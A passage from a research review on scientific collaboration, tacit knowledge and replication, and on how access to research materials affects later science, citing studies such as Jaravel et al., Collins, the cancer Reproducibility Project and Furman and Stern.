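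The loss was larger for inventors who had done more of their patenting with the dead partner. Patents that survivors produced without that partner fell by about 3%, compared with about 9% for all their patents. Much of the loss therefore consists of joint inventions that were never made, and survivors did not make up for them by inventing more with other people. The loss was also larger when the partner had earned more than the survivor, while losing a partner who had earned less had no clear effect.

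Jaravel and colleagues considered whether a partner is hard to replace because good matches are rare or because two people need years to learn to work together. If the problem were finding a match, inventors surrounded by many others in the same specialty should have lost less. They found new co-inventors sooner, but their earnings and patents fell just as far.

Time together, by contrast, predicted the loss well. Each additional year between a pair's first joint patent application and the death added roughly $980 to the survivor's annual loss of earnings, about a quarter of the average loss, which was about $3,900. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that partners build up team-specific capital, meaning skills and knowledge that are useful only when they work together. Part of this capital may be tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, but tax and patent records can't show what the partners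 knew.

This part of the evidence is weaker than the finding that deaths cause losses. The timing of a death may be close to random, but the year two people began working together is not. Pairs who met early in life may have had more in common from the start. Jaravel and colleagues adjusted for the survivor's age at first patent and at the partner's death, but acknowledge that they still cannot interpret these comparisons as causal.

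### Colleagues in the same department

Sharing a workplace seems to matter much less than collaborating, at least for established researchers. The main evidence comes from Nazi Germany, where a 1933 law removed "non-Aryans" and people the regime considered politically unreliable from public posts. According to Onozuka's (小野塚, 2012) Japanese summary of the research, *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, universities dismissed between 13% and 18% of their researchers within two years. Those dismissed had better than average records, and several were Nobel laureates. Some departments lost more than half their scholars while others at the same university lost none.

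Waldinger (2012) used these differences to study physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities between 1925 and 1938 in *Peer effects in science*. He compared scientists who stayed in departments that lost many colleagues with those in departments that lost few or none, and found no evidence that the number or quality of local colleagues affected a scientist's productivity. An earlier version of the paper also looked at colleagues in the same specialty, such as the theoretical physicists in one physics department, and found the same result.

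Waldinger (2009) reported that losing a co-author, unlike losing a colleague, had strong effects. According to Jaravel and colleagues, he estimated that losing a co-author of average quality reduced publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The same contrast appears in the American data. Coworkers of inventors who died did not suffer, and co-authors of eminent life scientists who died were affected no more if they had worked at the same institution than if they had not.

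The German result has limits because the regime interfered with research everywhere, and a comparison between departments misses any harm that fell equally on all of them. Professors who stayed may also have taken over their dismissed colleagues' money and equipment, which could have hidden the harm from losing good conversation. The dismissals did harm students. Waldinger found that the quality of a department's faculty mattered a great deal to how its PhD students fared, although it made no difference to professors. He suggests that young researchers depend more on their department because they don't yet have a professional network outside it.

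### Entry by outsiders

The studies so far measure loss by the output of the people left behind. A field could still gain if others take up the subject. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, compared subfields after the premature deaths of 452 eminent life scientists with similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

After a star scientist died, former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the scientist's subfield and everyone else published 8.6% more, according to Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds*. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited and more likely to come from newcomers to the subfield. They also drew on a different scientific literature, so the newcomers were not simply finishing the dead scientist's projects.

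Whether a subfield's total output rises depends on how many of its papers came from the co-authors. In a subfield that publishes 100 papers a year, if outsiders write 80 of them, the changes add about 7 papers and remove about 4. If outsiders write only 60, the changes add about 5 and remove about 8. At these rates, output rises only if outsiders already write more than about 71% of the papers. A count of papers also leaves out that many of the new papers were highly cited. Still, a highly cited paper by a newcomer doesn't show that there was little left to find in the established group's line of work.

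Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while he or she is alive. The rise in entry after a leader's death is good evidence that the leader's presence discouraged entry, but it doesn't establish how. Outsiders may have feared hostile reviews, or they may have seen little point in competing with someone so good at the subject. In the second case, nothing improper kept them out, and their arrival might only partly replace the work the leader would have done.

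### Newly formed and long-standing teams

Studies of publication records can cover far more teams than studies of deaths, and their results tend to favour new teams. *Freshness, Persistence and Success of Scientific Teams* (Boekhout, Heemskerk and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier research linked fresh teams, whose members have seldom worked together, to greater originality.

The pattern appears across 482,566 papers from American Physical Society journals. A team's freshness is the share of its members who had not previously published with any of the others. Fresher teams scored higher on the disruption index, whether they had two, four or eight members. Scores fell with team size overall but rose with size among entirely fresh teams. Only 4.6% of eight-author teams were entirely fresh, compared with 54% of pairs, so freshness may explain some of the apparent advantage of small teams.

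However, the disruption index may be unfair to long-standing teams. A team that stays on one question will often cite both its latest paper and that paper's references, which lowers the paper's score. The example paper used earlier scored (6 − 4) / 20, or 0.1. If its authors write three follow-up papers of this kind, its score falls to (6 − 7) / 23, or −0.04. Cumulative research by one team would therefore lower its scores even if the original idea was just as new. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because someone who already has an unusual idea may recruit new people to pursue it. Fresh teams had no clear advantage in citations once the comparison accounted for how much their members had published before.

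Boekhout and colleagues measured impact by citations rather than the disruption index. They found 10.2 million persistent teams in 25.2 million publications, defined as groups whose members all kept publishing with one another over the same unbroken period. These teams lasted 4.4 years on average. For teams of every duration, the chance that a paper would be among the most-cited 1% in its field fell steadily after the second year, but was still above 1% in the last year.

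Boekhout and colleagues think that early success leads teams to stay together, which makes the decline hard to interpret. Suppose 100 new teams each have a 10% chance of a highly cited paper in any year. All 10 that succeed in the first year continue, as do half of the other 90. The 55 continuing teams then had a success rate of 18% in their first year and can expect 10% in their second, even though none has got worse. This selection doesn't obviously explain why the decline continued in later years, but it weakens the researchers' advice to look for new collaborators if a team has no success in its first few years.

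They add that it's best to take some existing collaborators along. New teams tended to succeed earlier if some of their members were already working together in another team, especially a successful one. Established teams did better if their members also began working with other people. These are correlations, but they suggest that a group can change its membership and still keep part of what its members have learned about working together.

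### How continuity could help insiders and deter outsiders

The results conflict less than they appear to. Jaravel and colleagues compared inventors who lost a partner with those who kept one, whereas Boekhout and colleagues compared a team's later years with its earlier ones. Two people may produce fewer breakthroughs in their tenth year together than in their second and still do much better than if they started again with strangers.

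Continuity may make collaborators more productive while making outsiders less willing to work on the same subject, which would be consistent with the findings on entry. The deaths provide direct tests of parts of this account. Co-authors and co-inventors do worse after losing a partner, and outsiders publish more in a subfield after its leading scientist dies.

The claim that long-standing teams deter outsiders is an inference. The 452 scientists were eminent, and their eminence may have kept outsiders away regardless of how long they had worked with their collaborators. An ordinary team of four that stays together for ten years may not deter anyone. A better test would be whether outsiders also publish more in a subfield after a less prominent member of a long-standing team dies.

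A field also can't count on newcomers to replace what a broken-up team would have done. Biomedical subfields have many researchers in related areas who can move in when a leader dies. But if only one small group works on a question, its break-up may leave nobody working on it.

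## Laboratory case studies and replication projects on tacit knowledge

The studies of deaths show that a lost partner is hard to replace, but they do not show what the partner knew. When a group breaks up, its papers remain, and whether others can continue the work depends partly on how much of the group's knowledge is in them. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down or cannot write down fully. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi first proposed that scientists have such knowledge (Collins, 2001). One of Polanyi's examples was riding a bicycle, which people learn by practice and can rarely explain.

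The definition covers two problems. If a scientist has left out a detail, a longer methods section would supply it. If she can't put it into words, or doesn't realise that it matters, somebody may have to watch her work to learn it.

### A laser that nobody built from papers alone

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the pressure of the gas. But at high pressure the electric current tends to jump across in an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this with very short pulses. It had a laser working in early 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The device, known as the TEA laser, was neither large nor expensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

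*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed members of each. He later interviewed staff at five North American laboratories involved in the transfer. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory where people knew the technique, or taken on someone from one.

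Secrecy is part of the explanation. The early articles were mainly claims to have been first, and the university laboratories saw one another as competitors. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little. More detailed articles and more forthcoming hosts could have solved this problem.

Builders also didn't know which details mattered. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a large, heavy capacitor that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then too long, so it had too much inductance (opposition to rapid changes in current) and the laser would not work. People who had visited another laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, and they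 could copy this frame without understanding why it was there.

Experienced builders could be wrong about the details too. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory found this impossible. A third shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to one another.

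Teaching also took time away from research. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted his development programme for a year.

Collins does not claim that building the laser from publications was impossible. He mentions a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, which researchers at an American university were following when he wrote, though they had first telephoned the article's writers to check the measurements. His finding that nobody succeeded from written sources alone is also hard to weigh, because he doesn't say exactly how many groups tried. If five tried, all five would fail about 13% of the time if each had a one-in-three chance of success, and about 3% of the time if each had a one-in-two chance. This is fairly good evidence that the literature was usually inadequate, but it doesn't rule out that a capable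 group would sometimes have succeeded.

### Sapphire and nuclear weapons

The laser took months to spread, but some techniques take much longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a measurement that a group at Moscow State University made about twenty years before anyone in the West repeated it, in the summer of 1999. The experimenter sets a small sapphire cylinder vibrating and times how long the vibrations take to die away. The longer they last, the higher the crystal's quality factor, or Q. Part of the skill is finding a support that absorbs none of the energy, because a poor support makes the measured Q too low.

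The best Western experiments could not match the Russian times. Scientists who fail to match a result cannot easily tell whether the original claim is wrong or their own technique is worse. Collins attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge. An earlier version, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), emphasises personal contact and trust. Trust matters because few people would spend years trying to match a result they thought was a mistake.

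If know-how is held by people, a field could lose it by failing to train successors. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the existing designers, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". Anyone making them later would have to reinvent part of the process instead of just copying it.

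Their account of the first bomb, in The Independent, shows how easily experts underestimate practical work. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, expected producing plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected to be hard.

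The claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented remains a prediction. MacKenzie and Spinardi rely on the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers, who have some reason to think their own judgement is hard to replace. A later team would also have the important advantage of knowing that a bomb is possible. The inventors of the TEA laser, by contrast, had to persist despite written and verbal assurances that their idea could not work.

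These cases show that tacit knowledge can delay or prevent the transfer of a technique, and some of the ways this happens. Like other case studies, they can't show how often it happens, and sociologists have little reason to study a method that a stranger followed successfully from a paper. The laser and sapphire studies also concern physical apparatus. Collins argues that theory depends on tacit knowledge too. For example, a student solving an equation has to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, though no textbook lists every such rule. But everyone in a field learns these rules, so they are unlikely to stop one trained group from using another's work.

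### Two laboratories and one sample of breast tissue

A case from cancer research shows how a single unnoticed difference can block a transfer between two expert groups. *Sorting Out the FACS* (Hines et al., 2014) describes a collaboration between Mina Bissell's laboratory in Berkeley and Kornelia Polyak's at Harvard. Both were sorting human breast cells with a machine that shines a laser on one cell at a time. Fluorescent labels attach to particular proteins on the cells, and the pattern of light gives a profile of the cell types in the sample.

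The two laboratories could not reproduce each other's profiles. PBS's *Why Should Scientific Results Be Reproducible?* describes how they found the reason. The researchers ran the experiment side by side and noticed that one laboratory stirred its samples vigorously while the other rocked them relatively gently. Once both used the same method, their profiles agreed.

A difference like this could easily go unnoticed when two groups exchange protocols. An instruction to agitate the sample would describe both methods correctly, so neither group would have a reason to ask about it. The detail was easy to write down once somebody knew that it mattered, but the groups had no way to find it among the hundreds of other small differences between their laboratories until they watched each other work.

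Bissell describes another failed experiment in *The risk of the replication drive* (2013). Her collaborators had worked in her laboratory and knew its methods well. The two groups exchanged cells and gels and traced the failure to cells from an external cell bank, not the method. If the collaborators had never learned the technique in person, both groups might reasonably have blamed the collaborators' technique first.

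Sharing documents and materials is sometimes not enough for different labs to get the same results. Olena's *Potential Causes of Irreproducibility Revealed* describes a study in which five groups treated cultured cells with cancer drugs. The groups shared protocols, reagents and cell lines but still got different results, and the researchers identified possible technical causes.

### What happened to 193 cancer experiments

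To find out how often written methods fall short, researchers need a larger sample, chosen before anyone knows which experiments will cause trouble. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology came close to this. Between 2013 and 2020 it tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published in 2010–2012, but finished only 50, from 23 papers (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*).

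The team first tried to write a full protocol for each of the 193 experiments using only the original paper, but it had to ask the original researchers for clarification on every one. For 17 experiments the gaps were small, such as a missing catalogue number. For 99, just over half, the team judged that it needed at least moderate clarification. In one of the worst cases, the paper did not give the number of cells injected into each mouse, the method of injection or the exact days of measurement.

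The original researchers were very or extremely helpful for 79 experiments (41%), and some tracked down former colleagues at other institutions to fill in details. For 61 experiments (32%), they were no help at all or did not reply. Some questioned the value of replication and declined to assist. Others gave answers that were little use, such as that they had used "a standard procedure". Helpfulness was only weakly correlated with the amount of clarification needed (−0.20).

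Most of the missing details in these examples were easy to write down, so they are better evidence of poor reporting than of knowledge that nobody could express. The later stages of the project come closer to testing for such knowledge. By then outside referees had approved protocols for 87 experiments, often with the original researchers' advice. The team started 76 of these experiments and had to change the procedure in 51, but managed to make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those.

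In one experiment, at least 80% of the cancer cells had to carry an added gene before the team could implant them in mice. The team never reached that level, even with new cells, new genetic material and changes the original researchers suggested. It stopped because of the cost, so it never tested the original finding. Another experiment relied on glowing tumour cells, and at first the team could not detect any glow, even though the disease was progressing. The team then selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find the right timing, and completed the experiment.

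The first experiment may have failed because the original researchers had a skill they could not describe, because the replication team made an unnoticed mistake, or because the method never worked as the paper reported. Errington and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation applies when a procedure fails. The modification figures therefore give only an upper limit on the role of tacit knowledge.

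The team finished 50 of 193 experiments, but this does not mean that the other 143 results were wrong. The team dropped some workable experiments to save money for those further along, and replications took an average of 197 weeks each. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers 11 papers for which the team began work but did not finish everything it had planned. Four of these produced no experimental outcomes, while five produced complete results for some experiments. The 50 completed experiments contained 158 effects that the team could compare with the originals. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* compares them using seven methods, because no single method can settle whether a replication succeeded.

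### Rebuilding machine learning papers

Software should be easier to pass on than laboratory technique, because a program is a complete written record of what the computer did. But a researcher who runs someone else's code also repeats any mistakes in it. A stricter test is to write new code from the paper's description.

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 independently, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). When he wrote to a paper's authors with questions, he succeeded about 85% of the time if they answered and about 4% of the time if they didn't. Researchers who answer questions may also write clearer papers, which would explain part of this gap, but it is so large that the answers themselves probably helped.

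Raff's figures describe an earlier period, and his own interests determined which papers he tried. Researchers can now use AI agents to run such tests on many papers with the same procedure. *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) gave agents 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference and asked them to reproduce the results without the original code. The original authors helped write the marking schemes. The best agent averaged 21% of the available marks. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs earned 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for an agent.

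These percentages give credit for partly finished work, so they can't be compared with Raff's share of papers reproduced. They also date from early 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Such tests could still help measure tacit knowledge, because an agent that cannot contact the authors has only the paper and its general knowledge of the field. If it succeeds, a competent reader could fill in any details missing from the paper.

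### Why independent agreement is more informative

The cases so far favour close contact between research groups. But a group that learns a method from another may also learn that group's mistakes, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence that a result is true than agreement between independent groups.

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and an experiment supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. One supporting result raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%. A second supporting result from an independent group raises it to 94%. But if the second group copies everything that could have misled the first, it will get the same result as the first whether or not the claim is true, and the probability stays at 80%.

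*Centralized Scientific Communities Are Less Likely to Generate Replicable Results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) looked for this effect in research on how drugs change gene activity. It compared 51,292 claims from 3,363 papers with the results of a large automated testing programme. Claims matched the automated results 19% more often than expected by chance if they appeared in one paper, and 45.5% more often if they appeared in several.

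Among claims with more than one published finding, those from more independent teams with more varied methods replicated better than those from centralised communities, in which the same people contributed to many of the papers and used similar methods. This is what one would expect if overlapping groups repeat one another's errors, but the study is observational. A few connected groups may dominate a topic because it is difficult or new, and its claims might then replicate less well no matter who studied them. The automated tests are also an imperfect standard, since a real effect can be absent in the particular cells they use.

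An outside group's failure to replicate a result can be weaker evidence against it, because the group may not have mastered the method. Suppose a skilled group fails to find support for the same claim 20% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false. A failure then lowers the claim's probability from 50% to 20%. An outside group without that skill might fail 60% of the time if the claim is true and 90% if it is false, so its failure lowers the probability only to 40%. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) warns that a single failed replication cannot conclusively refute a claim, and that a successful one does not guarantee that the original result was right.

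This uncertainty also makes failed replications easy to explain away. In one of the cancer replications, the team could not get all the original cell lines, and referees who saw the plan raised no concern about the substitutes. When the result differed from the original, referees suggested the cell lines had caused the difference. They might have been right, but Errington and colleagues point out that only further experiments could show it. Agreeing on the method in advance at least shows which objections people raised only after seeing the result.

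Scientists can sometimes share a skill and still keep a replication independent by using separate equipment or materials. In the seventeenth century Christiaan Huygens reported that water could seem to hang suspended in a jar inside his air pump. Robert Boyle could not produce the effect and rejected the claim. According to PBS, Huygens travelled to England and produced it in Boyle's pump, and it became an accepted fact. The demonstration ruled out a fault found only in Huygens's pump as the cause, but not an error in his technique.

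The timing of such comparisons can matter too. The Berkeley and Harvard laboratories learned that their results depended on how they shook the sample because they had developed different habits before comparing them. If one had trained the other from the beginning, their profiles would probably have agreed, and they might not have discovered the effect.

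## Natural experiments on access to research materials

A later group may lack the necessary know-how, or it may be unable to get the original materials, as happened in one of the cancer replications. Missing materials are easier to study than missing know-how because records often show when a material became easier to get, and the people who chose that date sometimes did so without regard to how promising the material was.

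### What a biological resource centre does

HeLa cells come from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, who died of cervical cancer in 1951. They grow so vigorously that they can take over a culture of other cells. In the 1970s Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators found that HeLa had contaminated dozens of widely used cell lines. Researchers who thought they were studying one kind of cancer could have been studying another, and the discovery cast doubt on decades of research.

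A biological resource centre authenticates, stores and distributes cell lines, microbes and other living research materials. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011), write that without such a centre, scientists usually request a material from the laboratory that made it. The laboratory's head may not want to help a rival, or may fear that someone will use the material to undermine the original result. Laboratories also seldom have the best equipment for checking a cell line's identity, and they tend to keep only what they need for their own work.

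A centre narrows the gap between private and public benefit described earlier, because it can spread the cost of testing a cell line over everyone who orders it. It also has a reputation to protect, and it supplies a scientist's friends and rivals on the same terms. When Furman and Stern wrote, the largest centre, the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia, held more than a million materials and sent out over 250,000 a year. The materials in their study cost $223 on average.

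Centres also keep materials with no known use. In the late 1960s researchers found a bacterium, *Thermus aquaticus*, in the hot springs of Yellowstone and deposited it at ATCC, although it had no obvious practical value. More than fifteen years later Kary Mullis used it to develop the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA, and won a Nobel Prize for this work.

### Three collections that moved

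The papers behind ATCC's materials collect many citations, but this could simply mean that people deposit their best materials. Furman and Stern needed materials that had arrived at ATCC for some other reason, and found them in three collections:

- The Salk Institute gave up its Tumor Immunology Bank in the early 1980s because of funding pressure. The bank's materials came from 72 papers.
- Sloan-Kettering transferred its Human Tumor Bank at about the same time, also for financial reasons that had nothing to do with the bank itself. This added 30 papers.
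- Adi Gazdar's collection moved in 1994 after he left the National Cancer Institute for a job in Texas. This added six.

Other scientists could already get these materials from the old collections, and no patents covered them. The study therefore compares access through a large centre with access through a small specialised collection, rather than with no access at all.

Furman and Stern matched each of the 108 papers with another from the same journal and year, in most cases the one closest in subject. They then counted citations to both groups each year up to 2001. Papers gain and lose citations as they age, and the total number of citations changes from year to year, so the model adjusts for both. In simplified form, it is

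expected citations = (paper's usual rate) × (effect of age) × (effect of year) × R^D

where D is 0 before the material reaches the centre and 1 afterwards. R is the effect of access, and a value of 1 means no effect. News of a transfer could spread early, and ATCC sometimes took two years to process a material, so Furman and Stern treated the three years around each deposit separately.

Their main estimate of R was 2.25, a 125% increase in citations. Across different versions of the model, the increase ranged from 57% to 135%. The increase grew from about 40% just after the transfer to over 125% ten years later, which is unusual because most papers are cited less as they age.

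### How much was access and how much was selection

In the same data, comparing citations only after the deposit would have overstated the effect of access. In a model that estimates both the earlier gap and the effect of the deposit, papers linked to the centre had 112% more citations a year than their matches before the deposit, and the deposit raised their citations by another 71%. If a matched paper gets 4 citations a year, the linked paper would get about 8.5 before its material moved and 14.5 afterwards. The linked paper would then have 3.6 times as many citations a year as its match, but access accounts for a factor of only 1.7.

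Papers about useful cell lines may also stay in use longer than other papers, wherever the cells are kept. When Furman and Stern allowed the linked papers their own trend with age, the estimated increase fell to 68%. When they dropped the matched papers and compared only papers whose materials moved at different ages, it was about 60%. They found no clear upward trend in the nine years before the transfers, apart from a slight and uncertain rise two or three years beforehand. The lower estimates therefore seem safer than the headline figure of 125%, and the steady growth over ten years is hard to separate from any tendency of these papers to stay in use longer.

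All but six of the papers come from two collections that moved within about two years of each other. If scientists became more interested in tumour cell lines during the 1980s for some other reason, that could look like an effect of the move. Matching by subject and journal reduces this risk but can't remove it.

ATCC's catalogue also lists a paper for each material, so users might cite that paper where they would once have cited a different one, or none. To test whether the listed papers were taking citations from others, Furman and Stern looked at closely related papers by the same researchers. Citations to these rose too, by 75%, so this doesn't seem to have happened. The rise also suggests that people were using more of the research, not just citing the papers listed in the catalogue.

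The increase was larger for papers from less prestigious journals: 116%, compared with 70% for papers from leading journals, according to MIT News' *How research goes viral*. One explanation is that readers trust a leading journal to have checked the work, so a certified cell line adds less. But the difference was significant only at the 10% level, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Easier access to engineered mice

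Some materials are hard to get because a company owns the rights to them. In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox, which lets researchers remove a gene from chosen tissues in mice, and on OncoMouse technology, which produces mice prone to cancer. DuPont placed strict conditions on academic use, including claims on future discoveries made with the mice. In 1998 it agreed with the NIH to let NIH-supported scientists use Cre-lox mice without these conditions, and a similar agreement on OncoMouse followed more than a year later.

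*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used the agreements to study what happens when access gets easier. According to Murray and colleagues' 2009 draft, the study followed citations to more than 2,000 papers that had each introduced an engineered or mutant mouse. About 10% of these mice came under the agreements, and the rest, made with other techniques or produced by natural mutation, served as the comparison group.

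Citations to papers on the affected mice rose after the agreements. A 2008 version of the study put the increase at 20–40%, according to Williams (2012) in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*. Most of the additional citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the paper before. The citing papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and used more keywords that were new to research on that mouse.

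Variety tends to rise with volume, because a mouse used in 40 papers will usually be linked to more keywords than one used in 20. The contrast between the two technologies is better evidence that access changed the kind of research, because in each case research grew at the stage where the restrictions had been tightest. Scientists had found Cre-lox mice hard to get, and after the agreement these mice received more citations in basic research journals. Scientists could already get OncoMouse animals but needed separate licences as they moved towards applications, and for these mice the increase came in applied journals.

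There is a standard argument against opening access in this way. If others can use a new mouse freely, its maker earns less from it and may not bother to make the next one. Murray and colleagues' draft sets this against a second effect, that openness makes it more likely that somebody will take the mouse further. In their model, the value of the first stage of a research line to the people who fund it is

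pA(pV − ψ − w) − w

Suppose each stage succeeds with probability p = 0.5, the finished product is worth V = 100, and the wage at each stage is w = 10. ψ is the part of the proceeds that openness transfers to the second researcher, and A is the chance of finding a second researcher. With restricted access, ψ is 0 and A is 0.5, so the first stage breaks even. If openness raises ψ to 10 and A to 0.9, the first stage is worth 3.5. But if A rises only to 0.6, the first stage is worth −1, and nobody would fund it.

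Theory alone can't settle whether openness discourages people from engineering new mice. The published study found that openness did not reduce the number of new mice. That result is reassuring for academic research, where scientists make mice mainly to use them and get credit for them, but it is weak evidence about companies that depend on licence fees.

The mouse study has a weakness that the ATCC study mostly avoids. Cre-lox was a fairly new technique in 1998, and its popularity might have grown faster than that of older methods under any licence. The agreements also changed the supply of mice. Russo reports in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* that the non-profit Jackson Laboratory got permission to breed and distribute Cre-lox mice. Scientists gained a legal right and a reliable supplier at about the same time, so the study can't show which mattered more.

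### Genes that only Celera had sequenced

Between 1999 and 2001 a private company, Celera, competed with the public Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. Celera published its draft in 2001 and stopped. By 2003 the public project had sequenced all the genes in Celera's draft and made them free for anyone to use. Until then, 1,682 of the 27,882 genes now known were available only on Celera's terms. University scientists could use the data for non-commercial work but could not redistribute it, and companies needed a licence for any product.

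Williams compared later research on Celera's genes with research on other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for the others. Diagnostic tests existed for 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. But part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance, so Celera's genes were less promising from the start. When Williams adjusted for earlier publications on each gene, the gap shrank from 0.88 publications per gene to 0.33.

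Williams also compared each gene before and after Celera's hold ended. Annual publications per gene rose by 0.11, or 45% of the average for all genes. This comparison controls for permanent differences between genes, but a newly sequenced gene might attract more papers after a year or two whatever its legal status.

The third test is more convincing because it uses only Celera genes, which were all sequenced at about the same time. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and Williams found no evidence that it had reached the more valuable ones first. Publications went up in 2002 for the first group and in 2003 for the second, and after that the two groups attracted papers at about the same rate. But the share of genes with a known link to a human trait or disease stayed lower in the second group through the end of the data, which is consistent with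 a permanent loss of about one year's progress. The difference was not statistically significant in some years.

Across all the tests, Williams estimates a loss of 20–30% of later research and product development. Some scientists may have worked on other genes instead, in which case the loss to science as a whole was smaller. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from competition with Celera, which may have led the public project to finish sooner.

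The restriction had this effect even though it was temporary and formally exempted academic research. Williams suggests that negotiating with Celera was risky for companies because they had to reveal their ideas to a firm that could develop rival products. Academics were unsure what the terms allowed, and one scientist didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

### Why patents on genes had less effect

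In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) found no comparable effect from gene patents. They compared genes in successful US patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, and also used differences in strictness among patent examiners. Neither method showed that patents had an important effect, on average, on later research or products.

The most likely reason for the difference is that a patent application discloses the gene's sequence, and a university scientist can work on it unless the owner objects. Celera's users had to accept its conditions before they could see the data. Surveys that Williams cites also suggest that trouble getting data, software and physical materials leads scientists to change projects.

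The other studies fit this explanation. Citations rose when ATCC, a better supplier, took over cell lines that no patents covered. DuPont's patents seemed to hold back research, but DuPont also restricted the supply of mice, which are harder to copy than a published sequence. Practical access seems to matter more than legal ownership, though this inference rests on only a few cases. The Celera case is also harder to interpret because the company was applying for patents on the genes it had sequenced, which may have worried researchers as much as the contract did.

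### Satellite images, code and AI models

*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) finds similar effects outside biology. It studies images from Landsat, the US programme that has photographed the Earth from space since the 1970s. When the images became cheaper and easier to share, scientists published more and better research based on them. Researchers in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited most. Newcomers often studied neglected regions near their own homes, so cheaper data also changed which places scientists knew about.

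Code, datasets and AI models resemble satellite images more than cells, because copying them costs almost nothing. Download counts are an unreliable measure of the value of sharing them, as are comparisons of citations to papers with and without public code. Both are subject to the selection problem that Furman and Stern set out to solve. Researchers are more likely to release code they are proud of, so papers with public code may be cited more because they are better. Similarly, many people may download a model because it is good, in which case they might have paid to use it. Download counts can also overstate use, since an automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times for one project.

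A causal study would need a change in access that was unrelated to how promising the work was. For example, a company might publish all its old datasets after a change in policy, or a hosting service might close and take hundreds of projects offline. Researchers could then compare later work on the affected projects with work on similar ones whose availability did not change.

Code and datasets that can be copied for free still need some of the services a resource centre provides. Code can stop working when the software it depends on changes, and two versions of a dataset can circulate under the same name, much as mislabelled cells did. Someone has to check that the files are correctly labelled and that the code still runs.

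### What materials can preserve after a team leaves

The ATCC transfers are the most relevant of these cases for short projects, because the people who had looked after the cells had lost their funding or moved away, which is ordinarily when a laboratory's materials disappear. After the transfers, citations to the associated papers rose, and the number of citing papers from institutions that had never before cited a given paper roughly doubled. A project's results can therefore remain useful after its team breaks up if somebody else certifies its materials, keeps them and makes them easy to get. A later group that gets the materials still lacks some of the original team's know-how, but if an experiment fails, it can at least rule out having the wrong cells.

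It is hard to know in advance which materials deserve this care. Furman and Stern divided the papers into four groups by their citation counts before the transfer. The most-cited group gained the least, at 49%. The two middle groups gained 143% and 101%, and the least-cited group gained 81%. A funder that preserved only materials from highly cited papers would miss much of the benefit.

Preserving materials also appears to cost less per extra citation than funding new research. Furman and Stern assumed that adding a material to a centre costs $10,000 and applied their 68% estimate to several kinds of paper. On that basis, each extra citation cost between about $240 and $1,030, compared with about $2,900 for one generated by funding new research at a top biology department. The saving in the 2010 draft ranges from about threefold to twelvefold, though MIT News reports it as tenfold.

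The lower end of that range is more relevant to an ordinary project, and even that may be optimistic. It assumes that a typical paper would gain proportionally as much as papers whose materials a specialist had already thought worth collecting. Many projects produce nothing that anyone will request, and a centre that accepted everything would spend most of its money on storage. The calculation also values citations to old and new papers equally, although a new paper adds its own finding and an old one has already been paid for.

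## Records of how alignment research is organised

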